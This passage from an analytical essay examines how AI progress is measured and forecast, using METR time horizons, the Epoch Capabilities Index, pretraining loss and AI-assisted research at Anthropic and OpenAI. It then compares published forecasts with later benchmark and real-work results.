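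This result is useful for forecasting the pace of progress but is a poor guide to what a model can do today. It also covers only one source of error, since it takes METR's choice of tasks as given. Changing the tasks in January shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth.

### An index with no zero

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, combines scores from 41 existing benchmarks into one number for each model, whereas METR uses its own tasks. A single benchmark can't track progress for long because it is too hard for much older models and eventually becomes too easy for new ones. The index links the benchmarks through models that were tested on more than one.

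Epoch AI borrows the statistics from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. The expected score follows another logistic curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

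For example, if two benchmarks both have s = 0.1, an old model that scores 73% on the first is 10 points above that benchmark's difficulty. If it scores 12% on the second, it is 20 points below that one's difficulty, so the second benchmark is 30 points harder. A new model that scores 95% on the first and 50% on the second is 30 points above the first benchmark's difficulty, and so 20 points ahead of the old model. Epoch AI estimates all the models and benchmarks together, and requires at least four benchmark results for each model.

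Only the difference between C and D affects the expected score. Adding 1,000 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving s. The data can't determine where zero is or how big a point should be, so Epoch AI sets both by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. GPT-5's score is 15% higher, but that doesn't mean GPT-5 is 15% more capable. If Epoch AI had chosen 10 and 30, GPT-5's score would be three times as high as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, and the index would fit the benchmarks just as well.

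An ECI score that rises from 75 to 150 has therefore not doubled in any useful sense. A straight line on an ECI chart means that models gain the same number of points each year, which is not a doubling trend. Epoch AI says that changes of slope are still meaningful, so a line that becomes twice as steep shows progress that is twice as fast on this scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, proposes using it to detect sudden accelerations. The calculation uses no data on dates or computing power, so it doesn't build a trend into the scores.

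In *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, Lewis (2026) objects that even the spacing between points comes from the statistical model. Lewis compares the index to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 need not be the same improvement as going from 115 to 130. People also design benchmarks around what current models can and can't do, so the scale changes as the models do. Lewis thinks benchmark results may show only which model is better, not by how much.

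If Lewis is right, a bend in the ECI line could come from the scale rather than from the models. The objection matters less for forecasts of particular results. A forecaster can extend the ECI line, convert it back into an expected score on a particular benchmark, and check that forecast against later models' scores, whatever the ECI points mean.

ECI points can be converted into doublings only by using METR's time horizon. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, the 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 would equal four doublings, or tasks 16 times as long. If models gained 15 points a year, the horizon would double every four months. The match was observed over a limited range and could change as METR adds tasks and Epoch AI adds benchmarks.

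### Comparing the units

| Measure | One unit | Meaning of "twice as much" | Why past values might change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | One switch | Twice as many switches | A different counting rule |
| Battery energy density | One watt-hour per kilogram | Twice the energy for the same weight | A correction to the record |
| METR time horizon | One minute of skilled human work | Tasks that take people twice as long | New tasks, human times or formulas |
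| Epoch Capabilities Index | One point on a scale fixed by two models | None | New models or benchmark results |

Transistors and watt-hours are physical quantities. Engineers may disagree about whether to count one or two components for each bit of memory, but the number of transistors in a 1975 chip doesn't change when a better chip comes out. By contrast, METR's estimate of the time horizon for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by more than half when METR changed its test tasks.

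Human time falls between a physical count and an abstract index. It has a true zero, and two hours is twice as long as one. But METR uses it as a proxy for difficulty, and a task that takes twice as long isn't necessarily twice as hard. The main advantage of human time is that people can get some idea of what a model can do from a horizon of eight hours, whereas they need other scores to interpret an ECI of 150.

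The doubling time also depends on the unit of measurement. Time horizons, measured in human time, double every 3.6 months. Suppose METR had instead measured the length of a task by the amount of code it requires, and that this grew with the square root of human time. The amount of code would double only when human time quadrupled, so the same agents, with the same successes and failures, would have a doubling time of 7.2 months. For this reason, the fact that transistor counts double about every 24 months doesn't show that AI is improving nearly seven times as fast as chips did.

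## Why the pace of AI progress has changed

Transistor counts kept doubling partly because chip companies roughly doubled their research every decade. The causes of AI progress have been much less steady. AI developers are increasing their spending at a rate that can't last, they changed how they train their best models in 2024, and they now give part of their research to AI systems. Several measures of progress have changed slope since 2024, and forecasters disagree about why.

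| Measure | Earlier pace | Later pace | Speedup | Date of break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index, best models | 8 points a year | 15 points a year | 1.9-fold | April 2024 |
| METR time horizon | – | – | 1.4-fold | October 2024 |
| Anthropic's version of the index | About 15 points a year | 29 points a year | 1.9-fold | October 2025 |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | Down 0.022 a year | Down 0.156 a year | 7.1-fold | February 2026 |

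The speedups are not directly comparable, because an index point and a unit of loss measure different things.

### Calendar time or investment

A forecaster can plot AI progress against the date or against an input such as effective compute. Both give the same forecast while effective compute grows at a steady rate. But suppose time horizons and effective compute have both been growing tenfold a year, and growth in effective compute then slows to fourfold a year. If horizons depend on effective compute, their doubling time lengthens from 3.6 months to six, and they grow 16-fold over the next two years instead of the 100-fold that extrapolating by date would predict.

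The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which forecasts when AI will fully automate coding and later surpass human experts, prompted an online argument about this choice of variable. One critic thought the date would remain the better variable until investment collapsed or AI greatly accelerated research. As evidence, the critic cited Moore's law, which fits the chip industry's yearly revenue and investment poorly, cumulative investment much better, and calendar time slightly better still.

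Another participant asked why a moderate change in investment wouldn't alter the trend if a massive one would. The reply was that many factors speed up or slow down progress, and their effects roughly cancel unless one becomes very large. Another objection was that chips and time horizons are different kinds of case, because chips follow an industrial learning curve while a model's abilities depend on the scale of its training. On this view, effective compute is the natural variable for AI.

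The chip evidence is too thin to settle whether progress follows the calendar or cumulative investment. It comes from a chart that an AI model drew, and the fit stops in 2010. The critic conceded that cumulative investment would probably fit better after that, but only because investment slowed as Moore's law was ending. Before 2010, cumulative investment and the calendar rose together, so a slightly better fit for one is weak evidence. For AI, a forecast that extends the trend by date becomes unreliable once developers run out of money to expand.

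### The speedup of 2024

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, according to Epoch AI. Five points correspond roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon, so the doubling time would have fallen from 7.5 months to four. METR's own data showed a smaller acceleration of 40%, which Epoch AI dates to October 2024. An acceleration of that size would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months.

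The usual explanation is reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for reaching correct answers. They used it to train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first of these, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, five months after the break in the index. This gap isn't a serious problem for the explanation, because a fitted line that can bend but not jump may have to bend before a sudden jump in scores to meet the later points.

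Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found such a jump. The paper fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each of four measures, then checked how well each curve predicted later results. For the index, METR's time horizons and a set of mathematics tests, a pair of straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves also did well, so the test could not establish an exact growth rate.

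The fourth measure, based on a machine learning benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not targeted. The data covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a change. Still, the result suggests that the speedup was greatest in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. The other three measures all depend heavily on such tasks, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a general speedup than it looks.

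### Anthropic's models since October 2025

From August to October 2026, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people examining research at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models at around twice its earlier pace, at least on well-specified tasks.

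The main public evidence of a speedup is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Scores for Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the scores gave speedups from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR suggests that the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's older scores are too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 or 3.

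Part of the gain may have come from a single jump. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), accepts that the public models alone could show one jump, when Claude Mythos arrived, and otherwise an unchanged pace. The unreleased models rule that out. But dprkay, in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well.

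This disagreement affects forecasts only modestly. METR's faster trend is 29 points a year, so the old one was about 15. Over two more years, METR's trend would add 58 points, while a trend 1.63 times as steep as the old one would add about 50. The difference is roughly half a year of progress at the old pace. If there had been only a one-time jump, without a faster pace afterward, the gain over those two years would be about 30 points.

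METR tentatively attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It is more confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, and it thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the speedup in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had seen internal data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and the computation used for each, along with forecasts for a future model. Mowshowitz notes that the public version omits the analysis of possible bottlenecks. It also omits METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speedup. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk and to disclose which findings depended on redacted material, but it warned that much of that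 material had several plausible interpretations. The public evidence that Anthropic sped up is therefore much stronger than the public evidence for any particular cause.

### Did reinforcement learning arrive late?

Nostalgebraist, the blogger who criticised Cotra's 2020 forecast for relying on Moore's law, suggests a less dramatic cause, large-scale reinforcement learning, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024). Nostalgebraist attributes the 2024 break to OpenAI's models, which began improving about twice as fast and took the lead. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled and they caught up. If AI assistance had doubled the pace a second time, the leading models should now be improving four times as fast as before 2024, and they aren't. Each company sped up once, so reinforcement learning may explain both changes if Anthropic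 benefited from it later.

This would also explain why METR's estimate drops to 1.4 when it includes other companies, since OpenAI's models were already on the faster trend during the baseline period. The timing is less convincing, because Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could reason at length, in February 2025, eight months before the break that METR measured. Nostalgebraist's explanation works only if the large gains came well after Anthropic first used the method.

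If Anthropic's line steepened only because reinforcement learning arrived late, it should stay straight at its new slope. If AI is accelerating research, the line should keep getting steeper as the models improve, and OpenAI's line should bend upwards again.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at AI progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, provided that AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic has already crossed it. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agrees that the risk of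 catastrophe from them was low.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Late reinforcement learning can't directly explain a change in pretraining loss, because developers measure it before that stage of training. The loss is

L = −(ln p1 + ln p2 + … + ln pN) / N

where each p is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next, and N is the number of pieces. Researchers also call it log-perplexity. A perfect predictor would score zero.

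*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), reports the losses of the company's models back to GPT-3.5. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct next piece of text rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses of 0.68 to 0.70.

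*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits a line with one bend to the losses of 13 models on code from OpenAI's codebase. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards.

The sevenfold speedup looks less remarkable when compared with OpenAI's earlier progress. GPT-4's loss was 0.08 lower than GPT-3.5's. Epoch AI's release dates put the two models a year apart, so the later pace is about twice that of the GPT-4 step. At 0.022 a year, the same fall would have taken more than three and a half years. Very little of the decline between 2022 and 2025 can therefore have come after GPT-4.

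The small drop in loss over three years is also less than the growth in computation would suggest. Under the 2020 scaling law, a fivefold increase in computation reduces loss by about 8%, or 0.07 from GPT-4's level. That law came from different text, so the figure is only a rough guide. Even so, OpenAI's loss fell at less than a third of that rate. OpenAI was improving its models in other ways. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5 because it could get better results quickly by expanding the training that follows pretraining. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more computation.

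*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on LessWrong, argues that the bend in the trend comes mostly from a backlog clearing. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra would have left time for another large training run, which outsiders think takes three to four months. OpenAI could then have used computing power that had built up while pretraining was stuck. gw treats this as the default explanation until a better one appears, but doesn't claim to be certain of it.

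The numbers fit gw's account. Since GPT-4, loss has fallen from 0.91 to 0.76, an average of about 0.04 a year, which is half the pace of the GPT-4 step. It isn't yet clear from OpenAI's record whether this is a delayed improvement or a lasting acceleration. If the cause was a backlog, loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used it up. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Pachocki expects that a similar burst of better training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to it.

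### Why loss and capability disagree

Between 2022 and 2025, the loss of OpenAI's models barely improved, while growth in capability scores sped up. GPT-4o and o3, for example, had about the same pretraining loss, Lorica reports, but GPT-4o scored 127 on capability and o3 scored 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. If the time horizon doubles with every five points, that 22-point gap would correspond to a time horizon about 20 times as long.

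In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), responded to Pachocki by publishing the company's own declining loss curve. Both were discussing whether AI companies could use loss to decide when to slow down. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. It is a weaker basis for a limit, because companies could respond by getting more out of reinforcement learning.

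In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured how much improvement happens outside pretraining. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, index scores at a fixed loss rose 52% as fast as the best scores, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. Lower loss would then account for roughly the other half of progress.

If that division held for OpenAI, a sevenfold speedup in loss would make capability improve nearly four times as fast (0.52 + 0.48 × 7.1 = 3.9). METR's time horizons show a much smaller speedup, with the estimated doubling time shortening only from 4.3 months to 3.6 during 2026. Ivanov warns that the half-and-half division may not apply to leading companies. Better prediction of OpenAI's code also may not bring equal gains elsewhere. The sevenfold figure is not an estimate of how much faster AI is improving overall.

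### How much faster research must go

Cotra explains why AI must speed up researchers far more than twofold to double the pace of overall progress. Computation and better algorithms multiply together in effective compute, so their growth rates add on a logarithmic scale. If c is growth from computation and s is growth from algorithms, doubling the total while c stays the same requires a new algorithmic rate s′:

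c + s′ = 2(c + s), so s′/s = 2 + c/s

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, which makes the rate of algorithmic progress proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of experimental computation. With the same amount of computation, tripling the rate takes nine times as much labour.

| Growth from computation, relative to algorithms | Required speedup in algorithms | Required increase in labour |
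|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 2.5-fold | 6-fold |
| Equal | 3-fold | 9-fold |
| 1.5 times as large | 3.5-fold | 12-fold |

The last row is close to the more cautious published rates, which are fivefold growth in computation and threefold growth in algorithmic efficiency. Cotra uses a range of four- to ninefold to allow for uncertainty about how much of the speedup came from AI.

Diminishing returns raise the requirement over time. Researchers find the easier improvements first, so keeping up even the old pace takes more research every year. In symbols,

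growth rate of A = k · √(L · X) · A^(−δ)

where A is algorithmic efficiency, L is research labour, X is experimental computation, k is a constant and δ is how quickly new improvements get harder to find. Suppose that the old pace required √(L · X) to grow 20% a year, and that hiring and computing each grew by that much. Tripling the pace means using up the easy ideas three times as fast, so √(L · X) must now grow by 1.2³, or 73% a year. If hiring and computing still grow 20%, AI's multiplication of labour has to double every year just to keep the new pace from slowing. A ninefold boost at the start would have to be about thirteenfold six months later.

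Cotra estimates that Anthropic now needs about a tenfold boost to its labour, as if its researchers did everything ten times as fast. Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about twelvefold. The agreement is encouraging but not very strong evidence, because people are poor judges of their own productivity and the model's estimate depends heavily on its inputs. For example, if computation and algorithms contribute equally, an overall speedup of 1.4 (METR's figure with other companies included) needs only about a threefold increase in labour. If labour counts for a third of algorithmic progress instead of half, tripling that progress takes 27 times as much labour.

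Measures of output can also be misleading. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold increase in code per engineer, which overstates the gain in useful work. When Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold boost, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argued that AI was very unlikely to be as valuable as having everyone do all their work, including meetings, four times faster.

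The feedback loop keeps accelerating AI progress only if AI's contribution to research grows faster than new ideas become harder to find. Suppose algorithms of quality A multiply research labour by A^λ, and δ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With computing and hiring held fixed, A's growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ/2 − δ), so progress speeds up if λ/2 is larger than δ and slows down if it is smaller. Cotra says that naively compounding the current acceleration gives superintelligence within a year. METR found no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, nobody has published a reliable estimate of λ or δ, and the supply of computing power for experiments can't grow nearly as fast as AI labour might.

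### The weaker loop in chip design

Computers have helped engineers design better computers for decades, by laying out and checking circuits too complicated to handle by hand. A participant in the argument over calendar time suggested that this feedback helped keep Moore's law on trend. If the feedback had been strong, transistor counts would have doubled faster and faster, or chipmakers would have needed fewer researchers. Instead, the doubling time lengthened, and research effort still had to keep rising. Better computers didn't help enough to offset the growing difficulty of the work, so chipmakers made up the difference with more people and money.

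Design was also only part of making better chips. A faster computer could check a circuit sooner, but it couldn't build a factory or perfect a new manufacturing process, and each new generation took years. AI companies can use a new model in their research as soon as they have trained it, to write code and run experiments that researchers would otherwise have to handle themselves. Chip history is therefore a poor guide to how strongly improvements in AI will feed back into AI research, though it does show that a technology can help improve itself for half a century without its progress speeding up.

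### The slowdown expected in 2026

In early 2026, one forecaster predicted that the fast growth of METR's time horizons would begin to slow that year and return to seven-month doublings in 2027. The forecaster reasoned that companies could at first expand reinforcement learning enormously at little cost because it used a tiny share of training computation, but that once it took a large share, it could grow only as fast as total computation. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could sustain the pace at which they were expanding reinforcement learning for only one or two more years.

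Suppose reinforcement learning starts at 1% of training computation and grows 100-fold a year, while the total grows fivefold. Its share would reach 20% after one year and 100% about six months later. After that, it could grow only as fast as the total. If time horizons doubled every 3.5 months for two years, they would end up about ten times as long as on the seven-month trend, and they would keep that lead if doubling then slowed to every seven months.

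No slowdown had appeared by November 2026. That month, Kinniment and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months, and even the slow end of their interval was well under seven months. Their fitted line includes earlier models, so it might barely show a change in the last few months. Anthropic's index scores were still rising at the faster rate in October. The forecaster did not expect a full return to the old trend until 2027, so it is too early to judge that part of the prediction.

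The forecaster may have correctly predicted that gains from reinforcement learning would shrink but failed to predict what would replace them. OpenAI's loss began falling quickly in February 2026, just as those gains were supposed to shrink. The forecaster had allowed that AI might speed up research enough to accelerate progress instead, which is how METR explains most of Anthropic's current pace. If gw is right about OpenAI, though, a backlog of pretraining research made up for the smaller gains there, and the slowdown may only be delayed.

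## How AI trend forecasts compare with later results and real work

METR's time horizon data go back only to 2019, too short a period for thousands of hindcasts like Farmer and Lafond's. But several forecasters published numerical predictions for AI in 2025 and early 2026 and later checked them against results. Most had predicted slower progress than occurred. In data from inside AI companies, however, agents finish much shorter tasks unaided than the benchmark trends imply.

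### Forecasts of time horizons

At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research saw good reasons to expect very fast progress, since AI companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning. An eight-hour time horizon by August seemed possible to him. GPT-5 came out that August with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) concluded that progress had been faster than the historical rate but had included no very large jumps. Horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer record. A one-time bump from OpenAI's o3 model could explain the difference.

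Greenblatt expected a doubling every 170 days for the next two years, and lowered his estimate of the probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%. One reader asked whether the revision gave too much weight to a single release, since OpenAI might have built GPT-5 to be cheap to run rather than as capable as possible.

The forecast of a 170-day doubling time was close at first. GPT-5's horizon on METR's revised tasks is about 3.5 hours, so the forecast gives 5.5 hours for late November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. METR estimated 5.3 hours for that model. Progress then outpaced the forecast. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, and even the slow end of their interval was 149 days. Part of the gap comes from METR's change of tasks, which by itself shortened the measured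 doubling time.

On 14 January 2026, when Opus 4.5 held the record time horizon of about five hours, Cotra forecast the record for the end of the year. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours. Cotra raised this to 24 in case the faster recent pace was real, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. In February, METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours.

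Taken literally, that was more than a doubling in two and a half months. But METR's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours is consistent with anything from no progress to a doubling every three weeks. Cotra was persuaded partly by results outside METR's tests, where agents had written a web browser and a C compiler and ported a large game. Such jobs would take people weeks or months, though they are unusually well specified. By March, Cotra's guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours. A 3.6-month doubling time, starting from 12 hours in February, gives about the same result.

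The original 24-hour forecast was almost certainly too low, but it is hard to say by exactly how much because METR warned in May that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Extending METR's 4.3-month doubling time from Opus 4.5, instead of using the long-run trend, would have given a forecast of about 41 hours.

### Todd's review of 18 months of forecasts

The broadest comparison so far is *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, by the writer Benjamin Todd (2026). It scores forecasts by AI researchers, company leaders, the public and superforecasters (people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events). It also includes Todd's own forecasts, mostly made for a forecasting panel from August 2025.

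| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics problems) | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (contest programming) | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
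| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that what they promised within six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months.

Todd gives two reasons for the misses. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster pace since 2024 would last, so Todd often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster pace continued. Todd also underestimated how much steady progress raises a low test score, where going from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as going from 10% to 20%.

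That rule fails at high scores, because a score of 60% can't double. The odds, or the number of right answers for each wrong one, work across the whole range. Todd had predicted 32% on FrontierMath for 2026 and 97% for 2030, a 69-fold increase in the odds over four years. At that rate, going from 40% to 94% would take three years. AI systems scored 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% about nine months later.

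Experts' forecasts were least accurate for research mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance by December 2027, partly out of doubt that skill on problems with known answers would carry over to unsolved ones. Forecasters had no benchmark trend to extrapolate for that step.

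Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment by now. Todd's review also covers only one period, in which progress sped up. Almost anyone who leans towards a long-run average will underestimate progress in such a period, though their forecasts would look sensible if progress slowed next year.

### When the trend beat judgement

GPT-5's 80% horizon, as measured by METR, was 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, a discussion thread on LessWrong. Extending that figure to the end of 2026 gives quite different forecasts at the three rates in Greenblatt's review.

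| Doubling time | Where the rate comes from | 80% horizon at end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | Long-run trend | 2.3 hours |
| 170 days | Greenblatt's expectation | 3.3 hours |
| 135 days | Pace during 2025 | 5.7 hours |

Most forecasters on the panel predicted three hours, close to the figure in the middle row. Todd predicted six, close to the figure in the bottom row, and in October considered that forecast on track. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks, but the recent trend was clearly more accurate than both the consensus and the long-run average.

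The recent trend was a less obvious choice at the time than it seems now. METR had noted in its first report that horizons might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024, but *METR Time Horizons* points out that only six data points supported the faster rate.

Trends were also more accurate than judgement when forecasters expected faster progress. Greenblatt made a reasonable argument for an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but the actual horizon was less than a third of that. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development, used an accelerating curve. According to a commenter in tdo's thread, it showed an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025, but METR's estimate did not reach three hours until April 2026. Its revenue forecast was too low, with the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65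 billion. Todd cites an estimate by the scenario's creators that events have moved 70–90% as fast as they described, which makes it one of the more accurate forecasts of the period.

### Success rates inside OpenAI

All of these forecasts concern tests, except those of revenue and work tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, gives data on the use of coding agents by the company's own researchers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main estimates. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents finished an estimated 23% without human help in March and 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimated share rose from 13% to 35%.

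Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than they had on the shorter ones in March. The length of the tasks they could do therefore more than doubled in seven months, whichever curve one fits.

METR's logistic curve can convert the same figures into time horizons. If the typical task lengths in the two groups are 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the 50% horizon rises from about 51 minutes in March to 2 hours 13 minutes in October, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 16. This second result is shaky because the curve is fitted to only two groups of tasks, and 16 minutes is far below the typical length of either. Still, the same data can suggest fast progress or near-stagnation, depending on which success rate the forecaster cares about.

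Length also only partly explains why these tasks are hard. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Researchers evidently find the agents worth using anyway, since some spend as much as $23,000 a day on them, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

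Two months earlier, in its September report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI had announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Such a system could still fail most four-to-eight-hour tasks when nobody steps in, but a reader who saw only the announcement would have guessed a much higher success rate. OpenAI expected overall progress to speed up by less than its measures of coding and experiments.

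### Naam's critique

The writer Ramez Naam thinks such data refute the best-known forecasts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he estimated METR time horizons from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index and compared them with horizons for real work at OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons from *AI 2027* were more than 110 times as long as either company's.

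Naam also gives a benchmark-based estimate of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. The internal horizons are therefore about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. OpenAI's 12 minutes is close to the 16 minutes calculated above from its success rates.

Naam blames the way people build benchmarks. Test designers need answers that a program can mark, so they choose clear-cut tasks and leave out the messiness of ordinary work. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report for its leading model, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research and development, though parts of the work are becoming automated.

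Naam's article replies to three objections, one of which is that the Epoch index may not be the ideal measure. A flaw in the index could hardly explain the whole gap, though. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at five index points per doubling, the conversion would have to be wrong by about 25 points, which is more than the difference between the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

Another objection is that Anthropic, which has published little comparable data, may be far ahead. This could explain part of the factors of 133 and 177, which are based on the best models from any company. It does not explain the factors of 33 and 41, because for those Naam matched the estimates to the models in use.

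The third objection, that some real tasks are impossible, is stronger than it sounds. Suppose 19% of the tasks that researchers hand to an agent can't be done, because the idea is wrong or the data don't exist. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, the agent must then solve nearly 99% of the possible ones. With METR's curve and the slope used earlier for a hypothetical agent (β = 0.6), this makes its 80% horizon 32 times shorter but its 50% horizon only 1.7 times shorter. The drop in the 80% horizon would account for nearly all of the gap at OpenAI. Nobody has shown that the share of impossible tasks is anywhere near 19%, but a comparison at 80% success depends heavily on that share, and a comparison at 50% would be much less sensitive to it.

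Naam has better evidence for his claim that real work lags behind the benchmarks. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI also found its models doing worse on employees' real tasks than on METR's original ones. How much this matters for a forecast depends on whether the gap is growing. If benchmark horizons doubled every 3.6 months and real-work horizons stayed 33 times shorter, real work would reach each benchmark level about 18 months later but improve just as fast. Naam argues that the gap is widening, and the 50% horizons calculated above support a weaker version of that claim. If benchmark horizons double every 3.6 months and real-work horizons every five, the gap doubles about every 13 months.

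### METR's tests of judgement

In its November update, METR added tasks that a program can't grade. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, but its staff found none of the designs useful. It also asked models to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people.

Models have also improved on these tasks. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". This is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless a design can meet the bar without being useful. METR's Matt Putz expects that trends on tasks of this kind will remain hard to establish. Two ratings a year apart aren't enough to calculate a doubling time, and a forecast of fully automated research requires a doubling time for judgement as well as for coding.

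### A forecast from METR's November estimate

If horizons on the tasks that METR can measure keep doubling every 3.6 months, they would become ten times as long in about 12 months, because a tenfold rise takes log2 10, or 3.32, doublings. At the ends of METR's 95% interval for the doubling time, 2.1 and 4.9 months, the rise would take about 7 and 16 months. Counting from the estimate's publication on 20 November 2026, horizons would reach ten times their length around November 2027, with a range from June 2027 to the end of March 2028.

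This assumes that progress follows a smooth line and that only its slope is uncertain. Farmer and Lafond's random walk adds a lasting shock each year, so the variance from future shocks after τ years is K²τ, where K is the size of a typical yearly shock. METR's interval replaces the other term in their formula, which covers uncertainty about the trend.

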